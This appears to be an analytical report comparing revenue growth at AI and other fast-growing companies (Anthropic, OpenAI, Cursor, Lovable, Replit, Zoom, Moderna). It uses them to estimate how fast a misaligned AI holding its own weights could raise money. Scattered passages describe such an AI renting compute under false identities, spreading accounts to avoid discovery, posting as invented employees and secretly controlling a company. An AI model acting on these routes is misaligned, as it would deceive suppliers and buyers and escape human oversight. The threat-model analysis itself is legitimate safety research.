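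Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from use that violated its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts believe that much of this was distillation, in which someone queries a model an enormous number of times and trains another model on the answers. The estimate suggests that established companies do not reliably spot customers they do not want. It is weaker evidence about how well they screen suppliers, because a large buyer usually checks a seller more carefully than a seller checks a buyer.

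### OpenAI from ChatGPT to $50 billion

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free in November 2022 and began selling a $20 monthly subscription the following February. It had sold developers access to its models since 2020, but press reports put its 2022 revenue at only about $28 million. OpenAI says its annualised revenue was about $2 billion by the end of 2023. That means its revenue doubled roughly every two months during ChatGPT's first year, nearly as fast as Cursor's did on its way to $100 million.

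After that, growth was slower but steady. According to KSL, annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024, $20 billion at the start of 2026 and almost $50 billion in September 2026. If the 2024 figure is for the end of the year, revenue doubled about every seven months throughout. Leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* show recognised revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025.

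OpenAI's sales depend more on consumers than Anthropic's do. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by August 2026, and Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people were paying for it by December. Axios reported in the summer that OpenAI was on track to earn over half its revenue from businesses by the end of the year.

OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. The report attributes this at least partly to the poor reception of the GPT-6.2 models. Huxiu gives some support for this, reporting that GPT-6.2 took 5.9% of spending on models through APIs, the interfaces that let other software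 use them, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.2 until 17 November, so its reception can't explain why revenue was flat in October and early November. Competition is a likelier reason for those weeks.

The stall shows the risk of extrapolating from past growth. A forecaster who did so on 30 September, after almost three years of doubling every seven months, would have predicted about $61 billion by the end of November. The actual figure was $11 billion lower, even though the company had a famous product and more than 100 million paying users.

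### Why $70 billion became $50 billion

The $70 billion reported for OpenAI in September was calculated using Anthropic's gross method, while the $50 billion figure excludes the partners' share of certain sales. According to Mills, the higher figure was produced because investors wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic's.

OpenAI's recognised revenue fits the lower figure. Huxiu puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, so OpenAI's was about $10 billion, or $40 billion at an annual rate. A company growing by half in a quarter could average an annual rate of $40 billion over the quarter and end it at $50 billion. OpenAI's target for the end of the year was also $70 billion. A reader who mixed up the two could conclude that OpenAI had hit the target three months early, although by its own method it was $20 billion short.

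The size of the revision also suggests that the two companies have different deals with their partners. Anthropic's revenue would fall by only about 8% under OpenAI's method, because about half of its sales go through cloud partners, which keep about 16%. OpenAI's figure fell by 29%, from $70 billion to $50 billion. Even if all of OpenAI's sales went through partners, which is far from the case, a drop that large would mean leaving out 29 cents of each dollar of partner sales. If half did, as at Anthropic, it would mean leaving out 57 cents. Assuming that the whole revision comes from partner sales, OpenAI's partners probably keep a much larger share of what customers pay than Anthropic's do.

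The choice of method changes how the race between the companies looks. Anthropic's run rate at the end of September was probably around $75 billion, judging by the figures for July and October:

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price paid by customers | About $75 billion | About $70 billion | 7% |
| Partners' share removed | About $69 billion | About $50 billion | 38% |

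The second row better shows how much each company has to spend, although both would still have to pay for computing and staff. The first row more closely reflects demand for the models.

Their formulas for annualising revenue may differ too. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes OpenAI's formula as subscription revenue combined with a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. This sounds similar to Anthropic's formula, but OpenAI's projection could assume that usage will keep growing, whereas Anthropic assumes it will stay at the level of the last 28 days. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. OpenAI has also not yet published a prospectus, so outsiders can check Anthropic's run rates far more thoroughly than OpenAI's.

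### What each company had before its first dollar

Investors backed Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, before they had anything to sell. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in 2022, with most of the second sum coming from people connected with the crypto exchange FTX. It used this money to hire researchers and buy computing power to train Claude. In February 2023, a month before Claude's release, it announced a partnership with Google's cloud business, so it had a major supplier of computing power before it had many customers.

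OpenAI took longer. It began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, with pledges from wealthy backers, and first sold access to its models in 2020. By then, Microsoft had invested $1 billion and built a supercomputer for it. ChatGPT came out almost seven years after OpenAI began. Microsoft has remained central to the business. About 81% of OpenAI's direct cost of delivering its products in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

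A misaligned AI that had a copy of its own weights and was about as capable as the models these companies sell could skip the two years and hundreds of millions of dollars that Anthropic needed to build its first product. It is therefore fairer to measure Anthropic's growth from that product's release, after which the company took ten months to come close to $100 million a year in revenue.

But the AI would still need computing power to serve customers, and would have to pay for it before earning much income. At the Opus 5.5 prices above, annual sales of $100 million would require 10 million coding tasks at $10 each, or about 27,000 a day. Anthropic could handle that much work because investors had paid for capacity in advance and cloud companies were willing to supply it. An AI that started with almost nothing would have to rent a little capacity, sell what it could and use the proceeds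 to rent more, unless it stole computing power or found a product that needed less of it.

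## Cursor: sales to developers, and dependence on suppliers

Cursor, the AI code editor, reached $100 million a year in revenue before it had a large model of its own. Instead of paying to train one, it bought access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But those suppliers then began selling their own coding tools, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor.

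### How the editor spread

Four MIT students founded Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, in 2022. According to *SpaceX x Cursor* (Granda, 2026), Cursor began as a fork of VS Code, a popular code editor from Microsoft. A fork is a separate version built from the same source code, so programmers did not have to learn an unfamiliar tool.

Sacra's *Cursor* describes a product whose AI finishes the current line when a programmer presses the Tab key. Pressing Tab again makes the AI's next predicted edit, which may be in a different file. The programmer can also ask for a change in a chat window and review it before accepting it. Later versions can take on whole tasks, with up to eight agents working at once.

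Cursor's free plan includes 2,000 completions a month. The Pro plan costs $20 a month and the Business plan $40 per user, and in June 2025 Cursor added a $200 plan with 20 times as much usage as Pro. Cursor used product-led growth, in which people find, try and buy a product without a salesperson. A programmer could try Cursor for free, pay to keep using it and recommend it to colleagues. Once enough of a team had joined, their employer had a reason to buy a company-wide contract with central billing and stronger privacy controls.

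Programmers were already paying for similar help. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had offered AI autocomplete since 2021 and had an ARR of $400 million by November 2024, according to Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. Cursor's was $65 million that month, so Cursor had to win over existing buyers more than create a new market.

Cursor's early revenue came mainly from individual subscriptions. At $20 a month, about 417,000 subscribers would bring in $100 million a year. So the checks that large companies run on new suppliers probably did little to delay Cursor's first $100 million, and an AI selling software to individuals could avoid those checks too. But Cursor was not an anonymous seller. Its backers included a co-founder of Stripe and a former head of GitHub, and it raised $165 million between August and December 2024, more than its annual revenue at the time.

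### From $100 million to $4 billion

Cursor's annualised revenue then grew fortyfold in less than a year and a half. The first figure below is from Asplund and the last is from Sacra. Komo's *How much has Anysphere raised?* gives the dates in between. The figures come from company announcements and outside estimates, not audited accounts.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Approximate doubling time since the previous row (months) |
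|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $100 million | – |
| June 2025 | $500 million | 2.4 |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | 5 |
| February 2026 | $2 billion | 3 |
| May 2026 | $4 billion | 3 |

Cursor's growth was slowest in the second half of 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public and Cursor made an unpopular pricing change. It sped up again in early 2026, as did Anthropic's, so better models may have helped both companies.

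By then, most of the money came from businesses. Sacra puts large corporate buyers at about 60% of revenue. Franco's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* reports annualised business revenue of $2.6 billion, or 65% of $4 billion. More than 50,000 engineering teams used Cursor, and its customers included nearly 70% of the Fortune 1000. If those teams accounted for all the business revenue, they paid an average of around $50,000 a year each, enough for about 100 people on the Business plan.

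The number of users also suggests that $20 subscriptions had become a small part of revenue. Granda counted more than a million daily users in April 2026, when the run rate was $2 billion. A million people paying $20 a month would bring in only $240 million a year.

Programmers' recommendations helped Cursor get into these companies but were not always enough. Many large companies block new development tools for security reasons and use GitHub's instead. Cursor added audit logs and other security controls to persuade them, and in February 2026 it hired a head of worldwide sales.

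### Why more use could mean larger losses

Cursor's subscribers paid a fixed monthly price, while Cursor paid its suppliers for every token. A long coding task can cost $10 at Anthropic's Opus 5.5 prices. A $20 subscription would cover two such tasks a month, and a subscriber who ran twenty would lose Cursor $180 before its other costs. The heaviest users could therefore be the most expensive to serve, especially as programmers moved from autocomplete to agents.

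In June 2025, Cursor began charging for usage. The $20 plan now included $20 worth of model access at the suppliers' list prices, or about 225 requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4, according to a news summary in Simplify's *Anysphere*. Some customers used up their allowance after a few prompts and faced unexpected charges. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, apologised and offered refunds. Even after the change, Cursor was still losing money on individual accounts in April 2026, according to Sacra.

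Charging for usage also does not help a company undercut its own supplier. Suppose an AI developer spends $4 on computing to complete a task and charges Cursor $10 for it. Cursor must charge more than $10 to make a profit, but the developer could charge its own customers $7 and still make $3.

Anthropic became such a competitor when it launched Claude Code in February 2025. By the end of the year, Claude Code's run rate had passed Cursor's. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reached $1 billion in January 2026, according to Asplund. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that OpenAI had also considered buying Cursor's maker.

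In March, Fortune (2026) described a wave of social media posts declaring that "Cursor is dead". One of Cursor's investors said that several startups in his portfolio were moving away from it, and Cursor's head of engineering had left. But Cursor's revenue doubled between February and May, so other customers' spending more than made up for any customers who left.

### Cursor's own models

Cursor responded to the competition by declaring a state of emergency and making its own models a priority. It had trained the first, Composer, on data from its users and launched it around October 2025. Cursor had an advantage that a new seller would lack, because it could see which suggestions many programmers accepted and how they edited their code.

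Composer 2 costs $0.50 per million tokens it reads and $2.50 per million it writes. At those prices, the $10 task above would cost $1.25, and Cursor's own cost is presumably lower. If Composer did the work equally well, a $20 subscription would cover 16 such tasks instead of two. Cursor also began sending requests to cheaper models where it could. At three large companies, its automatic router reportedly cut costs by 30% to 50% compared with using Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but that is too few to show what a typical customer would save.

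These changes helped Cursor's gross margin. Sacra describes it as slightly positive by April 2026, although Asplund still put it at about −20% in an article on the SpaceX purchase. But Cursor could not simply drop its suppliers. Granda calls the freedom to choose among models Cursor's strongest defence against competitors, and Composer alone would not provide that freedom. Training a better model also required a great deal of computing power, which Cursor did not own either.

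### The sale to SpaceX

SpaceX had the computing power but lacked users. It had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, along with the Colossus supercomputer. The investor Tunguz puts the weekly volume of xAI's models in April at 90% below its peak.

On 21 April, SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion. If it didn't, it would pay $10 billion for their joint work. In the announcement, quoted by The American Bazaar, SpaceX said it aimed to combine Colossus with Cursor's product and "distribution to expert software engineers". The companies signed a binding agreement on 16 June and completed the sale on 14 August, with SpaceX paying entirely in its own shares.

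The $60 billion price was 30 times Cursor's run rate in April but 15 times in June, because revenue had doubled. *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion* (Nusca, 2026) reports that each of the four founders held 4.5% of the company, so each stake was worth about $2.7 billion. The owners therefore gained far more wealth by selling the company than they could have saved from its revenue by then.

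A misaligned AI that secretly controlled a fast-growing company might try to do the same, but a buyer paying billions would normally investigate who owned the company. The AI would also need a person or legal entity to hold the shares it received. Even the $10 billion payment for joint work, five times Cursor's annualised revenue in April, depended on SpaceX trusting an identifiable team.

### OpenAI's withdrawal and return

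The sale also put Cursor's supply of models at risk. On 28 August, two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed 12 November as the end date for supply. OpenAI would provide no new models in the meantime. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. That admission concerned distillation of OpenAI's models. According to IDC (2026), Cursor posed the same risk because it generates many of OpenAI's answers to coding problems, which would be valuable training data for xAI's model, Grok.

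Musk replied, "I couldn't care less", and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy, Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory. According to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Collab Following SpaceX Acquisition*, he said the companies were talking and that Cursor had long treated OpenAI's platform as neutral infrastructure. He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic.

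That percentage is hard to reconcile with Cursor's payments to OpenAI. 凤凰网's *与马斯克断交，OpenAI失去了一家10亿美元大客户* (2026), a Chinese report on a WIRED article, says that Cursor was among OpenAI's five largest customers at the start of 2026. In the spring, OpenAI expected more than $1 billion a year from Cursor. If $1 billion bought 5% of the traffic and the rest cost as much per token, Cursor's total bill would have been $20 billion, five times its revenue.

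OpenAI's share may have fallen after the spring. In July, Cursor began offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Much of the remaining traffic could also have been cheap autocomplete. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of core products, objected that token counts did not measure revenue or value, and asked Truell to explain the calculation.

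Cursor could still turn to other suppliers. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) argues that Anthropic's terms gave it even broader grounds than OpenAI had to stop supplying Cursor, but that Anthropic was buying computing power from SpaceX, Cursor's owner. Asplund puts those purchases at $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX.

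In the end, OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. It extended the deadline in November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement added stronger protections around the use of its models and their answers.

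Windsurf, a smaller competing AI code editor, had much less time to react when it lost a supplier. Anthropic cut off its access to Claude in June 2025 with less than five days' notice, according to Beam AI, a company that sells AI agents. Windsurf had an ARR of $82 million in July, when Google hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Cognition, another AI coding company, then bought the business. It is unclear how much the loss of Claude contributed to the sale.

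Cursor could have replaced any one of its suppliers at some cost, but not all of them without changing its product. It still grew at record speed, partly because its suppliers also earned more as it grew. Needing inputs that others control is therefore not enough by itself to keep a misaligned AI's early growth below the record.

An AI with a copy of its own weights would depend on suppliers of computing power instead. If it rented that power under a false identity, the supplier could close the account as soon as it discovered the deception. Cursor's contract gave it 76 days' notice, and its owner could negotiate openly for more time. The AI could spread its work across several suppliers, as Cursor did, but each additional account would give someone another chance to discover it.

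## Lovable: word of mouth, a known founder and a small staff

Lovable, like Cursor, built its product on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but most of its customers can't program. A user describes an app or website in ordinary language, and Lovable writes the code for its pages, server and database. The user can then ask for changes in a chat and publish the result with one click. At launch, paid plans started at $20 a month for 100 requests, according to Sacra's *Lovable vs Bolt.new vs Cursor*.

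Lovable set its record with little money, growing to almost $100 million of ARR on about $25 million of funding. *Lovable's CEO targets enterprise customers* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it had raised more than $225 million by November 2025. Of that, $200 million came in the week before it announced $100 million of ARR. Its small early funding makes Lovable a closer match than Anthropic or Cursor for an AI starting with very little, though it did not start from nothing either.

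### The following before the launch

Lovable grew out of GPT Engineer, a free program that the developer Anton Osika released in mid-2023. Users typed a description of the software they wanted into a command window, and the program used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the code. Osika published it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and it collected 40,000 stars (public bookmarks) in two months. Ecosyste.ms, which compiles data on open-source software, counted 54,075 stars in May 2025 and about 700 more by September. At that rate, GPT Engineer would have had around 53,000 when Lovable launched in November 2024.

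The paid version is better evidence of what Lovable started with, because programmers who bookmark a free tool are not necessarily customers. Osika and a co-founder, Fabian Hedin, launched that version, gptengineer.app, for non-programmers in late 2023, and Contrary Research reports that it gained hundreds of paying users overnight. According to a launch announcement on Mårten Wiman's profile page on Product Hunt, a site for new products, GPT Engineer had more than 50,000 users in 140 countries before it relaunched as Lovable. Lovable let the web app's existing users keep their logins and kept their projects online.

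Eight days after the relaunch, Lovable had 3,000 users and $1 million of ARR, according to Sacra, so its eight-month record is almost the same length whether counted from the relaunch or from the first $1 million. The users paid an average of about $28 a month each. At that price, 6% of GPT Engineer's existing users could have supplied the first $1 million alone, although it is unclear how many of them subscribed.

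By a rough calculation, this head start may have saved Lovable about six months. A seller with 10 paying customers would have to double that number 8.2 times to reach 3,000. Lovable's ARR doubled about every 0.7 months in its first three months, and even at that pace, this would take nearly six months. So an AI that matched Lovable's growth but began with 10 customers might need about 14 months to reach $100 million instead of eight.

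People seem to have followed the project more than Osika himself, who had only 2,620 followers on GitHub in the month of the launch, according to Ecosyste.ms. An AI might be able to attract a similar audience by releasing a free tool under a false name, though it would face far more competition than GPT Engineer, which came out when few such tools existed. Osika had co-founded an earlier startup, Depict, which probably made it easier to recruit staff and raise money.

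### How users brought in other users

Lovable bought almost no advertising, according to The AI Corner's *How Lovable hit $400M ARR in 14 months*. Instead, its users published the apps they built or posted short videos of building them. Some of the people who saw these then tried Lovable and shared what they built too. In late 2024, few people had seen a working app appear from a typed sentence, so a ten-second video could make them curious. Lovable also ran joint promotions with companies such as Supabase, whose customers were already interested in building software.

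Users who paid nothing could still spread the product. The Next Web's *Vibe coding platform Lovable becomes fastest-growing software startup ever* (2025) reports 2.3 million active users in July 2025. Like Cursor, Lovable needed at most 417,000 subscribers paying $20 a month to reach $100 million of ARR, so more than four in five of the active users were not paying.

The **viral coefficient**, K, is the average number of new users that each user brings in:

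K = people who see the product through one user × share of them who sign up

Suppose an app builder starts with 1,000 users. Each publishes one project, which 20 people see within two weeks, and 3% of those people sign up. Each user therefore brings in 20 × 0.03, or 0.6, new users on average, so K is 0.6. The first 1,000 users bring in 600, who bring in 360, who bring in 216. The total approaches 1,000 / (1 − 0.6), or 2,500, and growth stops unless new users arrive some other way.

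If 6% sign up, K is 1.2, and each group of new users is larger than the last. After 12 weeks, or six rounds of sharing, the product has about 12,900 users. Growth also depends on the cycle time, which is how long each round takes. If 20 people still see each project, but within one week instead of two, there is time for 12 rounds and the total reaches about 48,500.

Lovable does not appear to have published its coefficient. If a cycle took two weeks, K would have to be about 1.3 for sharing alone to double users every 1.2 months, Lovable's average pace on the way to $100 million. The real figure was probably lower, because press coverage and excitement about AI also brought in users. K also tends to fall as a product spreads, since more of the people who see it have already tried it or decided not to.

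The loop had become very large by August 2026. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) reports more than 60 million projects and over 900 million monthly visits to apps built with Lovable. That averages about 15 visits per project each month, including repeat visits and visits from people who never notice which tool made the app.

But the number of new projects has grown much less than revenue. Users were starting about 700,000 projects a week (100,000 a day) in July 2025. In November 2026 they were starting 1.2 million a week (Verna 2026, *How did Lovable grow so fast?*), while ARR had risen sixfold over the same period. Most of the later revenue growth therefore seems to have come from customers spending more per project, including the large companies whose staff had started using Lovable on their own.

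An AI could design a product that spreads the same way, because the people sharing their projects would not need to know who ran the company.

### Revenue and staff

The ARR figures below come from Founded and Sacra's *Lovable*. *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) gives the staff numbers for July and March, and Dataconomy gives the December number. The August number is an estimate based on Tech.eu's *Lovable’s valuation doubles to $13.3BN as raises new funds* (2026), which reports a plan to increase staff by 50% to 450.

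| Date | ARR | Doubling time since previous row (months) | Employees | ARR per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $100 million | – | 45 | $2.2 million |
| November 2025 | $200 million | 4 | 120 (December) | $1.7 million |
| February 2026 | Over $400 million | 3 | 146 (March) | $2.7 million |
| May 2026 | $500 million | 9 | – | – |
| September 2026 | $600 million | 15 | About 300 (August) | $2.0 million |

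Lovable's growth slowed sharply after February 2026. It added $100 million of ARR in that month, but the next $200 million took seven months. Verna's figure for mid-November is still "over $600 million". Earlier in the year, Lovable's chief revenue officer, Ryan Meadows, said ARR could top $1 billion by the end of 2026, according to Briefly's *AI vibe coding darling Lovable is racing toward $1 billion in revenue*. To get there from $600 million, ARR would have to grow by two-thirds in six weeks.

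Lovable's February gain of $100 million was in ARR, which Osika told Nolan the company calculates by multiplying the previous month's revenue by 12. Monthly revenue therefore rose by about $8.3 million, though headlines described Lovable as adding $100 million in revenue in a month.

A pricing change may also have made Lovable's ARR less stable. In Hg's *Lovable from zero to $400m in 15 months with CRO, Ryan Meadows*, Meadows describes moving business customers from a fixed price per user to charges based on use. More than 90% had moved by March, so one unusually busy month can now inflate ARR.

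Lovable reached $100 million with 45 people, which shows that a company can do so without first hiring hundreds. Much of their work was the kind a capable AI could do. Meadows says Lovable releases changes to its product 20 times a day and had no separate product department for the first 13 months.

Lovable's staff roughly doubled between March and August, while its ARR rose by about half. The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* combines revenue from the spring with a staff number from March, which makes the company look leaner than it probably was. Lovable plans to use its latest funding to win more business customers, who probably need more staff attention than individual subscribers do.

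### Cancellations

Lovable calculates ARR as if everyone who subscribes for one month will stay for a year. If 10,000 people pay $25 each for one month and then cancel, they add $3 million to that month's ARR, but Lovable receives only $250,000. The amount Lovable collects therefore depends heavily on its cancellation rate.

There is little public evidence about that rate. TBPN Digest (2026), summarising an interview with Osika, reports that Lovable's net dollar retention is above 100%, but that some users experiment once and leave. Net dollar retention is another name for net revenue retention, the measure Sacra gave for Anthropic, and it can exceed 100% even when many customers cancel. Suppose 100 customers each pay $20 a month. If 60 leave and the other 40 increase their spending to $55 each, monthly revenue rises from $2,000 to $2,200, so retention is 110%.

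In the summer of 2025, people on social media began saying that Lovable was "dying". The newsletter Agent Pulse reports that US visits to Lovable's site had fallen from about 350,000 a week to 180,000. Osika responded with a chart showing net growth of about 15% in paying users, and said that the share of users still active after 30 days was rising. But net growth does not show how many people cancel. A company that gains 20 customers and loses 5 has the same net growth as one that gains 60 and loses 45. Despite the drop in visits, ARR doubled between July and November.

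Other evidence is less direct. Growth Unhinged, which compared customer retention across 3,500 software companies, says AI products have a "tourist problem", because many customers try one and move on to the next. *You (Still) Can't Vibe-Code a Product* (Brodzinski, 2026) revisits three businesses whose early sales had served as publicity for Lovable. One, Quicktables, reported €90,000 of ARR within two months, but its owner later sold it "with no fanfare". Customers whose businesses fail have little reason to keep paying Lovable, but three examples are far too few to estimate how often that happens.

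Cancellations could explain part of the slowdown in 2026. If a company loses 5% of its revenue to cancellations each month, it has to replace $5 million a month to stay the same size at $100 million of ARR, and $30 million a month at $600 million. Competition or a shortage of new users could produce the same pattern. Cancellations would matter less to an AI that wanted cash quickly than to a company trying to last, because the AI would keep what customers had already paid.

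### The growth lead's explanation

Elena Verna, who leads growth at Lovable, credits the company's growth mainly to its market, and doubts that any company could grow at this rate in a market that wasn't also growing very fast. Verna also credits a product that people recommend to friends, quick releases, a small organisation and employees' personal social media posts.

Verna also led growth at Dropbox, SurveyMonkey and Amplitude, none of which grew like Lovable, and says that techniques that never worked before have started to work. Verna's own skill is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of Lovable's growth. But this comparison doesn't show how much was due to the market and how much to the product, because both were different at Lovable.

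The posts relied on the reputations of real people. Osika's posts gave Lovable its first spike in users, according to Growth Talent, and employees' posts then became more important. Verna says there that "every single employee is expected to do their own marketing". An AI could write posts for invented employees, but those employees would have no former colleagues to vouch for them.

As an insider, Verna can describe what Lovable did and what its staff believe worked, but can't know how fast it would have grown without the employees' posts, or how many failed startups posted just as often. Verna joined only in the months before November 2025, so Verna's account of the first $100 million is probably mostly second-hand.

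Verna also has a reason to make Lovable look good, since the article is itself an example of an employee marketing the company. Its emphasis on the market is more believable than the rest because it gives Verna and Lovable less credit. If that emphasis is right, an AI selling a similar product could benefit from the same demand, but only by entering the market while demand was still growing that fast.

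## Zoom, Moderna and Replit: how much growth came from outside the company

Elena Verna credits Lovable's growth mainly to its market, but Lovable has only sold in that market, so its history can't show how it would have done in a slower one. Zoom, Moderna and Replit allow a better comparison, because each had been in business for years before something outside the company changed. Zoom sells video calls, Moderna makes vaccines, and Replit runs a website where people write and host software.

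The COVID-19 pandemic was a **demand shock** for Zoom and Moderna, an event outside a company's control that suddenly changes how much of its product people want to buy. Replit benefited from a **platform shift**, a change in a technology many companies build on that makes new products possible. Here, the technology was AI models that could write working software. A demand shock mainly helps companies that already have something to sell, while a platform shift also gives newcomers a chance because they can build on the new technology as soon as it comes out.

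### Zoom before and after the lockdowns

The table gives recognised revenue from the two companies' annual accounts, in billions of dollars. Zoom's financial year ends in January, so its 2020 figure covers the year to January 2021.

| Year | Zoom | Growth | Moderna | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.62 | 88% | 0.06 | −55% |
| 2020 | 2.65 | 326% | 0.80 | 1,235% |
| 2021 | 4.10 | 55% | 18.47 | 2,200% |
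| 2022 | 4.39 | 7% | 19.26 | 4% |
| 2023 | 4.53 | 3% | 6.85 | −64% |
| 2024 | 4.67 | 3% | 3.24 | −53% |

Zoom was already growing fast before the pandemic, doubling its revenue about every 13 months. Zoom (2021) reported a 326% increase for the following year, equivalent to doubling every 5.7 months. Growth was even faster in the first months, when revenue rose from $188 million in the quarter ending in January 2020 to $664 million in the quarter ending in July, doubling every 3.3 months.

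If Zoom had repeated its 88% growth, its revenue would have been about $1.2 billion instead of $2.65 billion. By this rough estimate, the pandemic accounted for nearly three-quarters of the year's increase. The true share is probably higher, because Zoom's percentage growth had been slowing.

Zoom's *Shareholder Letter* credited the results to wider adoption and the company's "ability to execute under pressure". The second explanation has some truth, because Zoom grew faster than its competitor Microsoft Teams. Teams went from 20 million daily users in November 2019 to 75 million in April 2020, while Zoom went from 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. The two companies count differently (Zoom counts a person again for each meeting), but Zoom's growth was clearly much faster. The pandemic helped every seller of video calls, and Zoom won an unusually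 large share of the new users.

Zoom's year-over-year revenue growth fell from 191% in the quarter to April 2021 (Zoom, 2021) to 21% in the quarter to January 2022 (Zoom, 2022). In the latest full year, revenue grew 4.4% to $4.87 billion (Zoom, 2026), a rate at which it would take about 16 years to double. Zoom kept the customers it had gained, but it could not get near its earlier growth rate, even with a famous name and far more money than in 2019.

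### Moderna's orders in advance

By the end of 2019, Moderna had spent ten years developing medicines from messenger RNA, molecules that carry instructions for making proteins. It had no approved product and had accumulated losses of $1.5 billion, and its revenue came from grants and research partners. Two years later, its revenue was about 300 times as high, having doubled every 2.9 months on average. That is slightly faster than Anthropic's run rate grew in 2024, and Moderna kept it up for twice as long.

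Moderna reached $100 million faster than Lovable, counting from launch. US regulators authorised its COVID-19 vaccine on 18 December 2020, and Moderna recorded $200 million of vaccine sales by the end of the month, so it passed $100 million in less than two weeks. This was recognised revenue, not a run rate. Reaching $100 million of product sales took ten years from the company's founding.

Those two weeks were so productive because most of the work was already done. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health were able to settle on a vaccine design within days because they had already worked together on a related coronavirus. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. The US government then committed up to $955 million to the vaccine's development and, in August, agreed to pay up to $1.5 billion for the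 first 100 million doses.

Other governments also signed advance purchase contracts, in which a buyer commits to an order before the product is ready and often pays a deposit. By February 2021, Moderna had contracts to deliver $18.4 billion of vaccine that year, and it ended up selling $17.7 billion. So its 2021 revenue mostly measures how fast it could make and deliver doses, because it had already found the buyers.

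BioNTech, the German company that developed a messenger RNA vaccine with Pfizer, grew on a similar scale, from €109 million of revenue in 2019 to €19 billion in 2021. CureVac did not, though it had worked on the technology for longer than Moderna or BioNTech. It had a contract to supply the European Union with up to 405 million doses, but withdrew its vaccine after it proved only 48% effective in its main trial. The pandemic created an enormous market for all three companies, but they needed an effective vaccine to benefit from it.

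Moderna's revenue fell by 83% between 2022 and 2024, as far fewer people wanted further doses. An AI would struggle to copy even a short boom like this, because it would have to win the orders first. Governments paid Moderna in advance because they could inspect its factories and trial results, and they knew whom to hold responsible if it failed to deliver.

### Replit before and after its coding agent

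Replit's growth followed a change in what its product could build. Amjad Masad and two relatives founded the company in 2016 to let people write and run code in a web browser. It became popular with beginners, and half its users in 2021 were under 18. By April 2023 it had 22.5 million users, but a year later its annualised revenue was $2.7 million, or at most 12 cents per user.

Replit adopted AI early, but its early efforts brought in little money. *Replit* (Bello, Harrison and Chatterjee, 2025), a profile published by one of the company's investors, describes a series of attempts. Replit was one of the first companies to build on OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. It launched an AI coding assistant, Ghostwriter, in 2022, then trained a small model of its own, and switched to GPT-4 in September 2023.

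In September 2024 it released Replit Agent, which builds and publishes an application from a written description. Revenue then rose steeply:

| Date | Annualised revenue | Approximate doubling time since the previous row (months) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $2.7 million | – |
| About September 2024 | $2.8 million | Almost no growth |
| End of 2024 | $16 million | 1.4 |
| April 2025 | $70 million | 1.9 |
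| September 2025 | $150 million | 4 |
| End of 2025 | $300 million | 4 |
| April 2026 | $525 million | 5 |

The revenue figures for April 2024 and April 2025 are Asplund's estimates in *Replit at $70M ARR*. Replit (2025) announced growth from $2.8 million to $150 million in "less than a year". The last two figures are estimates from Sacra's *Replit*. The $16 million at the end of 2024 follows from the growth rate that report gives for 2025.

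The figures are reasonably consistent. Masad said in January 2025 that revenue had grown fivefold in five to six months, which would put it at about $14 million. But no auditor has published a check on any of the figures. Replit also did not disclose its revenue when it raised $400 million in March 2026, according to *Replit raises USD $400m, hits USD $9bn AI valuation* (Bacudo, 2026).

On these figures, Replit passed $100 million around the middle of 2025. That was about nine years after its founding and about nine months after it launched Agent, which is close to Lovable's record.

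Nearly all of Replit's growth came from users spending more. Its user count rose by about a fifth, from 34 million in January 2025 to just over 40 million in September, while revenue rose roughly elevenfold. A new brand or founder can't explain the growth, because Replit kept the same name, chief executive and basic service throughout.

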